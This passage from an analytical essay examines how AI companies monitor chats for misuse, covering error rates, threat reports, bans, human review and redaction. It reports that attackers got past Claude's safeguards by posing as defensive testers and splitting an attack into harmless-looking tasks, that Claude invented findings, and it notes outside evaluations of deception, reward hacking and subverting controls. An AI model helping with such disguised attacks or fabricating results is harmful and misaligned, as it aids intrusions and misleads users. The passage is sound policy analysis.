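A company has to store requests before it knows which ones will matter, so most of the stored text comes from people who have done nothing wrong. If it kept an account's history only after a first flag, it would lose whatever the user did earlier, and it would keep nothing from an attack in which every request looked ordinary.

Cost does little to limit the analysis. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

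Analysis across conversations can also reveal facts that no single chat contains. Anthropic's investigators established that two members of GTG-10007 were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, identified the school they studied in, and learned that one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. Few readers will mind that Anthropic investigated these two, but an ordinary user's history would support the same kind of inference. For example, unremarkable questions in separate chats about nausea, maternity leave and larger flats together suggest a pregnancy that the user may not have told anyone about.

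An investigation can also expose people because of where they work. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity that it linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some could also have had harmful uses.

Some of the people exposed had never chosen to use Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had been secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude. The forwarded requests included internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese companies, entered by an engineer who thought Kimi was answering.

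Summaries reduce how much raw text staff have to read, but a good summary of a month of someone's conversations could be more revealing than any one of them. Sumers and colleagues apply the same access restrictions to summaries as to the original text, which seems right.

### When more context helps the user

Companies can reply that stored history also protects innocent users, and Clio provides some evidence for this. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged each cluster with how worrying a separate model rated its conversations. Some clusters were flagged often but rated as little cause for worry, including help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Grouping the flagged conversations showed that the classifiers were repeating the same mistakes. Anthropic could find these mistakes from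 results for whole clusters, so this benefit doesn't require staff to trace conversations to named accounts.

Clearing a user of suspicion does require that user's history. The microbiology student's question about growing bird flu viruses looks much more innocent beside her lecture notes and practice exam papers. The threat report describes a researcher interested in bird flu who reached Claude from an unsupported region through a server in the United States, under an auto-generated username. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. The student and the researcher might ask some of the same questions, but their histories would look quite different.

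The student benefits only if the summary keeps the harmless parts. Tamkin and colleagues checked summaries of 200 conversations and found one main fault, which was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some requests and typically kept the more harmful ones. Newer models may do this less, but a summary with this fault could omit the student's weeks of revision and mention only two questions about bird flu.

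Even a user's full conversation history may not establish what they intend. Anthropic had thousands of the researcher's messages and banned the account, but it does not claim that the researcher meant any harm.

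## What the published evidence says about effectiveness

A screener can catch nearly every attacker and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Serious misuse is so rare that even a tiny error rate among harmless users produces far more flags than all the attackers together. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real misuse, measures this problem:

precision = (*r* × *b*) / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

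Here *r* is recall, *f* is the false-positive rate and *b* is the base rate, the share of checked cases that are misuse. The numerator is the share of all cases that are both misuse and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged.

### Twelve innocent users for every attacker

Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or 1,200 people, attempts serious misuse. A screener with 93% recall flags 1,116 of them. If it also flags 0.1% of everyone else, that adds about 1.2 million innocent users, and fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct.

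A second stage could check only what the first has flagged. If it recognises 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 1,004 attackers and 12,000 innocent users remain flagged. Precision rises to nearly 8%, but the two stages together miss 196 attackers, compared with 84 for the first stage alone.

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody outside the companies knows the base rate, and the companies may not know it either, but the result depends heavily on it:

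| Assumed share of users attempting serious misuse | Attackers flagged by both stages | Innocent users flagged by both stages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 | About 10,000 | About 12,000 | 46% |
| One in a million | About 1,000 | About 12,000 | 8% |
| One in ten million | About 100 | About 12,000 | 0.8% |

The example also assumes more favorable error rates than any single published test supports. Its 93% recall is close to that of Reflection AI's Iris probe, but at the same threshold the probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, more than five times the false-positive rate assumed in the example.

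The two stages' errors are also correlated, but the calculation treats them as independent. The harmless conversations that reach the second stage are those that resemble dangerous ones, such as a virologist's questions about transmission, so the second stage is more likely to flag them too. If it wrongly flags 10% of them instead of 1%, about 120,000 innocent users remain flagged and precision falls below 1%. The correlation helps with real attackers, because those flagged by the first stage are probably the more blatant ones, and the second stage may catch more than 90% of them.

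Finally, the example counts people, whereas the published rates count prompts, conversations or chunks of conversations. A person who has 20 harmless conversations in a week could be falsely flagged in any of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per conversation and independent errors, about 2% of users, or 24 million people, would be falsely flagged at least once that week. The real number is probably much lower because the same people, such as biologists and security engineers, are flagged repeatedly. Attackers who send many harmful requests also give the screener many chances to catch them, so recall per person may be higher than recall per request, unless they find a wording that works and keep using it.

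How much precision a company needs depends on what it does with a flag. At 8% precision, automatic bans would be indefensible, since more than nine in ten of the people banned would be innocent. That precision could be acceptable if trained staff check each case before the company acts, although they would then read a conversation from each of 12,000 innocent people a week.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

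Threat reports, in which a company describes misuse that it has found and stopped, are the most detailed evidence from live use. For example, Anthropic reported disrupting an operation that it detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. Over the next ten days, staff mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them and notified affected organisations.

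The hackers had got past Claude's training by posing as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and telling Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate by itself. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second, while the hackers approved the main steps. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection.

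This is solid evidence that monitoring can catch a skilled and well-funded attacker, but it did so only after a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic doesn't say when the operation began, so outsiders can't work out how long the hackers were active before anyone noticed. Anthropic detected them because their activity was persistent, which suggests that a group sending fewer requests from more accounts might have lasted longer. Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers afterwards and began to prototype systems for earlier detection.

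Claude's mistakes, as well as monitoring, helped limit the damage. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so a company can't count on errors as a safeguard.

It is harder to judge whether the bans ended the campaigns or only interrupted them. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. A group that loses its Claude accounts can switch to a competitor's model or run one on its own computers, where nobody monitors it.

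### What threat reports leave out

Anthropic assigned codes to 37 groups in its September 2026 report, which covers nine months and seven areas of harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* calls it the company's most detailed account of misuse. The report is also one of the few to include biology, but its biological cases involved research that "could have led to biological weapons", as the Associated Press put it in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (WDBO). Whether these cases count as correct detections depends on whether misuse means planning an attack or doing risky research without permission. If it means only planning an attack, there is very little public evidence of biological attackers being caught.

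OpenAI's reports from June, August and October 2026 are about propaganda. The June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, described two clusters of accounts, probably Chinese, one of which produced comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. The October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covered a Russian campaign and an Iranian one. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) explains that the Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for.

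Propaganda has to appear in public, so journalists and researchers can check at least part of what OpenAI reports, and investigators can start from what they see online. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces the August case to AI-generated social media posts, which led investigators to a fake think tank and an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. The campaign seems to have reached few people. Someone secretly learning to grow a pathogen publishes nothing, so OpenAI's success against propaganda is weak evidence that it would notice that person.

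Outsiders also cannot see the conversations behind a case. The National (2026) quoted an anonymous user on X who complained, after the September report, that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair. Victims and police could confirm some of the cyber cases, since Anthropic notified them, but nobody outside the company can confirm a biological case in which the only evidence is a chat log.

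The largest gap in the evidence is how much misuse goes undetected. A company that found all 37 groups misusing its service could publish the same report as one that found 37 out of 1,000. Case reports prove that monitoring catches some misuse, and they can show how attackers work, but however many are published, they can't establish what share of misuse is caught.

Researchers could estimate the total number of criminal operations on a service, including undetected ones, with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. It requires two independent searches. Suppose a company finds 40 criminal operations on its service, and police and security firms, starting from the victims, find 20 that used the same model. If 10 appear on both lists, the company caught half of the outsiders' cases. If it also caught half of all cases, the total is about 80. The estimate will be too low if both searches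 tend to find the same easily detected attackers. The method would work better for cyberattacks, which leave victims with evidence, than for misuse in biology.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. *Platform Security* (2025) gives the totals for late 2024, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives those for the following six months, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July, gives the most recent.

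| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | About 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. This could mean more misuse, better detection, stricter rules or more fake accounts, and Anthropic gives no breakdown by type of harm that would separate these explanations. Its help pages list repeated violations of the usage rules, breaches of the terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban. A ban for signing up from the wrong country therefore adds as much to the total as a ban for seeking help with a nerve agent.

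Anthropic has also changed its description of what it counts. In August 2025, the description covered only violations of the company's Usage Policy. By January 2026, it also included breaches of the consumer and commercial terms and of the rules on supported regions. This change may affect comparisons with earlier periods, but it can't explain the eightfold jump, because the description was the same for both of the last two periods. Mass registration of fraudulent accounts seems a more likely cause, given the pools of thousands of accounts described in Anthropic's threat report.

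The appeals column is a poor measure of wrongful bans. Anthropic reversed 42,000 of 11.4 million bans in early 2026, or 0.37%. That would be the error rate if everyone wrongly banned had appealed and won, but only about 3.5% of bans were appealed. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans were wrong.

The number of accounts banned by mistake is probably between 42,000 and 1.2 million, a range too wide to be very useful. The higher figure is likely too high because fraudsters with thousands of disposable accounts seldom appeal. Innocent people also give up or open an account with a competitor, so the lower figure is likely an undercount. The share of appeals that succeeded tripled in six months, which is a reason for concern. Anthropic may have become less accurate as it banned more accounts, or more willing to give people a second chance.

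These figures cover only banned users, so they omit most of the people whom monitoring affects. The microbiology student, for example, doesn't appear in the table if a classifier blocks her question, or if a reviewer reads her chat and clears her.

OpenAI publishes less on this subject. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* counts government requests for data and reports about child abuse, but gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. The number of child-abuse reports doesn't show how many users were reported, because OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or image.

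### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online services moderate content. Article 15 requires providers to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, along with its possible rate of error.

In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that trained staff usually review violations that can lead to an account's closure, and that internal experts check the staff's performance. It gave no figure for how often either group is wrong. For automated moderation, it reported that a new version of its model had improved by 42% on an internal test, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve.

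That curve shows how precision changes as a company lowers the threshold to catch more misuse, and the area under it summarises it as a number between 0 and 1. Without the starting point, a 42% improvement could mean that a poor model went from 0.20 to 0.28 or that a decent one went from 0.65 to 0.92. Even with the starting point, the area wouldn't show how many innocent users the system flags at the threshold OpenAI chose.

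OpenAI published its 2025 numbers in spreadsheets. The accompanying *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* gives no error rate but explains how to read the counts. If OpenAI both removes a piece of content and closes the account, it counts two actions. It also counts warnings as suspensions, so the number of suspensions is a poor measure of how many people were locked out of ChatGPT.

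Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) likewise describes the classifiers, which are versions of Claude that each look for a particular kind of violation, and puts the numbers in separate templates. Anthropic says in the report that the EU's format does not always suit a service like Claude.ai. This complaint is reasonable, because legislators designed the DSA largely around services that host and spread other people's posts rather than private conversations with a model.

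The reports are also limited in scope. Anthropic's covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the law. OpenAI's covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom versions of ChatGPT, a video generator and a developers' forum, for users in the EU. That list doesn't include the API, an obvious route for automated cyberattacks.

Even an exact overall error rate for these reports would be of little use for judging biological and cyber monitoring, because spam, sexual content and harassment are much more common and would dominate the average. A biology classifier could be wrong nine times out of ten without visibly changing the overall rate.

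### What fuller disclosure looks like

OpenAI has shown that a company can publish much more. In November 2026 it released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, including images not catalogued before. It offers the tool free to vetted organisations, as one of the measures in its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. With the classifier, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes what data a model learned from, how well it performs and where it fails. The card has separate sections on results in live use, how to interpret precision there, differences between demographic groups and known limitations.

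Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. This implies higher precision, with each flag about 1.9 times as likely to be correct (1 ÷ 0.52). OpenAI's own figure is about twice.

Privacy assessments need results like this, which show a company intruding on fewer innocent people without giving up detection. But the comparison is relative, and a doubling from 40% to 80% would mean something very different from a doubling from 1% to 2% for the people whose pictures the system flags.

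OpenAI's partners reported some absolute numbers. At fal, a company that runs image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At the video company invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures are not directly comparable, because a ban is a different outcome from a confirmed image and fal's figure covers only the classifier's highest-confidence flags.

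A classifier's precision also depends on how common abuse is on the service using it. With 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, precision is 47% where one image in 1,000 is abusive and 0.9% where one in 100,000 is. A company that chooses a classifier based on its precision on another service could find that far more of its flags are false than it expected, so OpenAI was right to discuss this point separately.

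The model card also includes a result that makes OpenAI look bad and that an overall recall figure would have hidden. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, the system is more likely to miss the abuse of Black children.

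Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for revealing the gap and expect the company to find the cause. Other developers of such classifiers don't publish model cards, so nobody can tell whether their tools are better or worse. Published error rates also help organisations choose a sensible threshold and decide which flags need a human reviewer.

### Nothing similar for biology or cybersecurity

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a comparable account of its biological or cyber monitoring, though both release laboratory test scores. Reflection AI's paper on Iris comes closest to a model card, because it gives recall and false positives at the same threshold and includes results for ordinary coding sessions. But a language model labelled the test data, and the scores don't show what happened when a person reviewed a real customer's case that Iris had flagged.

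The figures from live traffic, such as the share of Fable 5 sessions that switch to an older model, mostly measure how often a system intervenes. They don't measure how many of those interventions were correct. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare the flags with its reviewers' decisions.

It presumably has the necessary records, at least where staff review flagged cases. A good start would be to publish, for each type of harm, how many cases the software flagged, how many staff reviewed, and how many they confirmed. Anthropic already does something similar for child abuse material. Of its 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for such material in early 2026, it attributes 12,614 to matches with known images and 2,018 to a classifier.

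Misuse is harder to confirm in biology. A reviewer can usually tell from an image alone whether it is illegal, but can't tell from a question about bird flu whether the person asking means harm. A confirmed case would often mean only that the user broke the company's rules. A company could report rule-breaking and evidence of harmful intent separately, though the second number might be very small.

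Recall is hard to measure in live use without invading privacy. In the worked example, the two stages together miss 196 attackers among 1.2 billion users, or about one in six million. To find one missed attacker by reading unflagged conversations at random, staff would have to read the chats of roughly six million people, a far greater intrusion than the monitoring they were checking.

A company can use planted tests to estimate recall, the share of misuse its safety team finds. It can give testers ordinary accounts, have them carry out realistic attempts at misuse over several weeks, and count how many the team finds without being warned. Since the company knows how many attempts it planted, it can calculate recall without anyone reading customers' chats. As with laboratory tests, the result would depend on how closely the testers resembled real attackers, but it would cover the whole process,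 including analysis across accounts and reviewers' decisions.

### Outside assessments

OpenAI supports outside testing as a way to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). SecureBio's tests support this view, since it scored GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards much lower than OpenAI did. But SecureBio sent questions to a model and counted refusals, which can't show whether OpenAI would connect several accounts or whether a reviewer would make the right decision.

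Outside researchers began to get deeper access in November 2026. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study or test AI models, would examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring systems. "Monitoring" here may not mean monitoring users, because companies also monitor their own models for signs of deception or sabotage.

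At least two embedded evaluation projects are about model behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them. Neither project will measure how well OpenAI catches dangerous users or how many harmless ones it flags.

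Critics also object that outside researchers get too little access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said they would get "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same criticism but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily.

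The terms could still serve as a model for an assessment of misuse monitoring. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will be able to judge how far to trust its conclusions. OpenAI's rules also cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors on the company's premises could compare flags with reviewers' decisions without any records leaving the building. But if they read the conversations themselves, more strangers would have access to private chats. Assessors would often need only counts and a small sample with names removed.

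Outsiders can test some procedures without permission. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the form that European users fill in to report harmful content to OpenAI. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. They then reported what the model had written. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

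Twenty reports from one account are a small sample, and the test measured how OpenAI handles complaints, not how well it detects misuse. The method would be difficult to use for biological weapons. Researchers who tried to obtain dangerous instructions would break the company's rules, could lose their accounts and, if they succeeded, would possess those instructions. Tests of this kind need the company's cooperation, so it has considerable control over whether they happen and what the public learns from them.

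### The reasons for withholding figures

Companies have a good argument for keeping secret the details that attackers would use. Anthropic kept Clio's cluster settings secret for this reason. The same argument applies to a classifier's exact threshold and its recall on requests disguised in a particular way.

The argument that disclosure would help attackers is much less convincing for precision. If Anthropic revealed that 8% of its biology flags were correct, an attacker would learn that the company often flags innocent people, but not how to avoid being flagged.

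Recall figures for a whole field are more sensitive, because attackers could use them to estimate their chances and pick a weaker area. OpenAI has still published test results showing that its monitor is weaker on difficult cyber cases than on biological ones. It also published the low recall for images of Black children, even though offenders in that field have every reason to look for gaps. The company evidently believes that the benefits of openness can outweigh this risk, so it would have to explain why the balance is different for biological weapons. It might be different, because a single missed case could do so much more harm. If so, the company could still give the figures to a regulator or outside assessor in confidence.

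OpenAI warns in its DSA cover letter that differences in services, user behaviour and legal duties may make the data hard to compare. Ban counts are certainly hard to compare, since one company may count every fake account while another counts only people who broke a safety rule. This is a reason to publish definitions with the numbers, as OpenAI did for its image classifier.

Rodriguez and colleagues identify a less respectable motive for not publishing, the fear of criticism and legal liability. The fear is rational, because the first company to admit that most of its flags are wrong will attract headlines, while a competitor with a worse system can stay silent and look better. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even if all of them would agree to publish under common rules. If the companies agreed to publish on the same day, or a law required them to, most of the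 disadvantage of going first would disappear.

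## Human review of flagged conversations

When software flags the student's question about growing bird flu viruses, an OpenAI reviewer can also look at the rest of the conversation and at her past behaviour. OpenAI describes this material only as "relevant" and gives no limit in days or messages, so the reviewer has to decide how much of her history to read. A reviewer looking for the lecture notes that would clear her could also come across a question about her health in the same conversation.

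### What a reviewer can decide

A reviewer who doesn't dismiss the student's case can give it low priority. If the case suggests serious real-world harm, OpenAI sends it for a deeper investigation, where staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI says only a limited subset of cases reaches this stage, and some of these lead to a decision about whether to call the police.

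If a reviewer finds an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, so the user has to appeal from outside the service.

Reviewers' conclusions can also reach a user's family. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can't read the teenager's chats, but OpenAI may alert them if its software and the reviewers who read the chats detect possible signs of acute distress. The alert includes only what the parents need to keep the teenager safe.

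A company can reduce how much its reviewers read by giving them a summary first, as in the Anthropic system that Sumers and colleagues described. If the summary suggests a violation, the reviewer also reads a random sample of the user's other exchanges. This is a sensible way to catch misleading summaries, but it exposes unflagged messages to the reviewer.

### Why companies use people at all

The main argument for human review is that most flags for rare, serious misuse are probably wrong, so automatic bans would mostly punish innocent people. In the earlier worked example, about 13,000 users a week were still flagged after two stages of software. At ten minutes per case, reviewing them would take about 2,170 hours a week, or 54 people working 40 hours each. OpenAI could easily afford that, so the loss of privacy for innocent users whose chats the reviewers read matters more than the expense.

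People can also notice context that a classifier wasn't trained to use. A violent paragraph means something different in a novel than in a message about a neighbour. Language models can increasingly make these distinctions too, which weakens the case for having a person read every flagged conversation. A company could let software dismiss obviously mistaken flags and require human review only before it bans someone or reports them. Fewer innocent users would then have their chats read, but the software would also wrongly clear some attackers.

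Human judgement is only useful if the reviewer understands the subject. OpenAI trains its reviewers on its policies and protocols, but its description doesn't mention training in virology or network security. A reviewer without that knowledge could easily mistake a textbook method for a dangerous one.

### How a banned user appeals

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to log in to the banned account at claude.ai and fill in a form so that the company's Safeguards team can investigate why the account was disabled. Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can. People banned from its personal plans for breaking the usage rules can still log in to export their data or delete the account.

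OpenAI also accepts appeals and says it reviews them "to confirm the outcome". It doesn't say whether someone other than the original reviewer handles the appeal, how long this takes or whether the user can see the messages that led to the ban. The last point is especially important for someone like the student, who could explain her question about bird flu in a sentence, but only if she knew it had led to the ban.

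Appeals correct some mistakes, since Anthropic reversed about one in ten of the bans appealed in early 2026. But whoever reconsiders a case may have to read more of the account, which further reduces the user's privacy. Bans may also affect some people who wrote nothing suspicious. The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* refers to reports of whole organisations losing access to Claude.

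### Who may open a conversation

Anthropic has the narrowest access rule for consumer chats of the three companies. By default, its employees cannot read them. The exceptions are when a user agrees to share a chat as part of giving feedback, and when designated members of the Trust & Safety team need to read one to enforce the usage rules.

For covered models, Anthropic promises that only a small set of approved reviewers can read retained text, and that they can't avoid having each access recorded in a tamper-proof log. But the promise is to organisations that previously had zero data retention (ZDR), and Anthropic's consumer privacy page doesn't mention the log. The student's chats may have the same protection, but Anthropic hasn't told her so. The promise to organisations also mentions a flag only as an example of what can lead to human review, so there may be other reasons.

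OpenAI allows access by a limited number of its own staff and by outside service providers, for four reasons:

- to investigate abuse or a security incident
- to help a user who has asked for support, or to fix a fault in the product
- to handle legal matters
- to improve the model, unless the user has opted out

OpenAI gives access to user conversations only to people who need it for their work, requires them to take security and privacy training, and says it monitors and logs all access. Its contractors have a duty of confidentiality.

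Some of Google's reviewers work for outside service providers, and they receive chats without the link to the user's account. But Google stores details such as the user's language, device type and location with reviewed chats, and these could help someone work out who wrote an unusual conversation.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read chats for safety | Designated safety staff | Authorised staff and outside contractors | Reviewers, including outside contractors |
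| Main stated limit | No access by default | Access only where the work requires it | No account link on chats sent to contractors |
| Record of access | Log that reviewers cannot alter, promised for covered models | All access logged and monitored | Not described in the Gemini privacy notice |

The evidence that these limits are followed comes almost entirely from the companies themselves. In describing their rules, none of the three companies names an outside auditor who has checked which employees open chats or why. Anthropic commissioned a privacy audit in 2026, but it tested the company's tool for studying groups of conversations, not what a safety reviewer can open.

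Anthropic offers eligible business customers audit logs of access to their data, so a customer could ask about an entry it didn't expect. The customer would still be relying on a log that Anthropic produced, and even a perfect log deters snooping only if someone reads it regularly. Consumers have no such option.

### Project Lily

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. The investigation was based on leaked internal OpenAI documents and real prompts. The contractors were reviewing conversations to improve the model rather than to find misuse, so they could read a user's chat even if the user had done nothing suspicious.

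The contractors read individual prompts and sometimes whole conversations, some of which included sensitive personal information. According to the documents, they were training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. To judge whether a reply is too flattering, a contractor has to read what the user said about themselves, and people often write to ChatGPT as they would to a therapist or friend.

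OpenAI hid usernames, but contractors could still see information about users from outside the chat they were rating. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a summary of the user's "memories" could appear above the prompt, sometimes showing what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where in the world they might live.

OpenAI responded that it tries to remove personal information before contractors see a prompt, and acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where the company tells users that people may read their chats, but it pointed to a help page after publication. One person who worked with the prompts told Cox they didn't think users "would imagine some contractor somewhere" was analysing their conversations. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human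 review to improve its models.

Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations and that third-party companies reviewed millions of chats without users' consent. OpenAI will probably point to its opt-out setting and help pages. The court may have to consider whether failing to opt out counts as consent, which is a separate question from whether European law required OpenAI to inform users more clearly.

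Project Lily shows how little the published rules limit the number of people who read conversations, though it can't show whether safety reviewers follow their rules. OpenAI's help page makes the same promise of need-to-know access for abuse investigations and model improvement, and hundreds of contractors evidently had access under that promise. There are probably fewer safety reviewers, but they may see more about each person because they look at behaviour over time and the company has to know which account to ban.

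### What automatic redaction misses

OpenAI removes personal information with software called Privacy Filter. The company released a public version in April 2026 and internally uses a fine-tuned version, one with extra training for particular tasks. The filter reads a text in one pass and labels each token as background or as one of eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web links, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

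The filter must also find where each item starts and ends. For each category, it can mark a token as the beginning, middle or end of an item, or as a whole item. Four labels for each of the eight categories, plus the background label, make 33 possible labels. A second step then picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, so that an "end" can't appear without a "beginning". Other software can replace each marked item with a placeholder. Users can tune the filter to mask more, which catches more personal details but also hides more harmless text.

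The filter caught 98% of the tokens it should have masked on its main benchmark, a large collection of synthetic texts. The model card, OpenAI (2026), also reports much harder English tests, in which the researchers varied whether the text gave a clue such as "my home number is".

| Share of items caught | Clue before the item | Clue after the item | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 99% | 96% | 89% |
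| Phone numbers | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Passwords and other secrets | 71% | 42% | 36% |
| Addresses | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| All categories | 86% | 71% | 58% |

The column without clues is a somewhat unfair test of the filter, since nobody could be sure what a bare string of digits means. The result for addresses is more worrying, because the filter missed more than half of them even when the words just before them indicated an address. It also did poorly when a clue came much earlier in the conversation. In one test, a user said that "marigold" would stand for an account number, and the filter became less likely to catch the number the later it appeared.

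Independent tests also found many misses. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the public version on 32 benchmarks without further training. On most of the personal-data benchmarks, the filter caught 70 to 85% of the items. In synthetic medical consultations it caught 82%, but only 32% of what it masked matched the benchmark's labels. The 32% is low partly because the benchmark counts only details about the person asking the question, not those about anyone else they mention. Uppala also required an exact match, so some of the "misses" were items the filter had partly hidden.

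A reviewer reads whole conversations, so the chance that at least one detail gets through is more important than the share of details caught. If a text contains *n* personal details and the filter independently catches each with probability *r*, the chance that it misses at least one is

1 − *rⁿ*

If misses are independent, a tool with 98% recall has a 33% chance of missing at least one of 20 personal details. With 95% recall, the chance is 64%. This helps explain why Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of the cases sampled in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), which tested ways of hiding race-related information from prosecutors before they make charging decisions. A tool that used the much larger model GPT-5.4 missed at least one name in 22.8% of cases.

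Most chats contain far fewer names than a criminal case file, but the number of chats is enormous. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) report phone numbers in 0.41% of real conversations from WildChat, which would be about 4,100 conversations in a million. At the rates in OpenAI's clue tests, the filter would miss about 330 of these if a clue always came before the number and about 1,750 if it always came after it.

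OpenAI's internal version may do much better than the public one. In the company's experiment on medical and legal questions, training on a tenth of the available examples raised recall from 80% to 96%. OpenAI hasn't published the internal version's results on real chats, so outsiders can't tell how often Project Lily's contractors saw a name or an address.

Even if the filter caught everything in its eight categories, most of the intimate material would remain. The categories don't cover illnesses, affairs or debts, and contractors couldn't judge ChatGPT's replies if the filter removed such details. A story can also identify someone without naming them, for instance if it mentions that the writer is the only midwife on a small island. OpenAI accordingly says that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool.

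Redaction is harder to use in misuse review, because the redacted details may be the evidence. A reviewer assessing a threat needs to know whether the user has named a real person and found their address. For questions about biology, though, a company could mask names and contact details at first and reveal them only if the case was escalated, since the reviewer could assess the student's question just as well without knowing who she was.

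### Do people hold back?

Human review may add to the chilling effect of monitoring if people write less freely when they think someone may read their words. *It's only a computer* (2014) tested a similar idea in health interviews. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had 239 people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen, and told some that a person controlled it and others that it was automated. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and tried less to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more openly, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

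The experiment is relevant to chatbots because the effect came from what participants believed. A person who thinks only software will read their words may say things they would keep from a human reader. But the participants who expected a human expected an operator to be present during the conversation. ChatGPT users face only a small chance that a stranger will read their chat later, which is a much weaker deterrent, so the effect on them is probably smaller.

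Like human review, a chatbot's memory may affect how comfortable people feel confiding in it. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared two chatbots, one that presented itself as a companion who remembered past conversations and one that acted as a stranger each time. Participants felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger when the first session was about emotions, but not when it was about facts.

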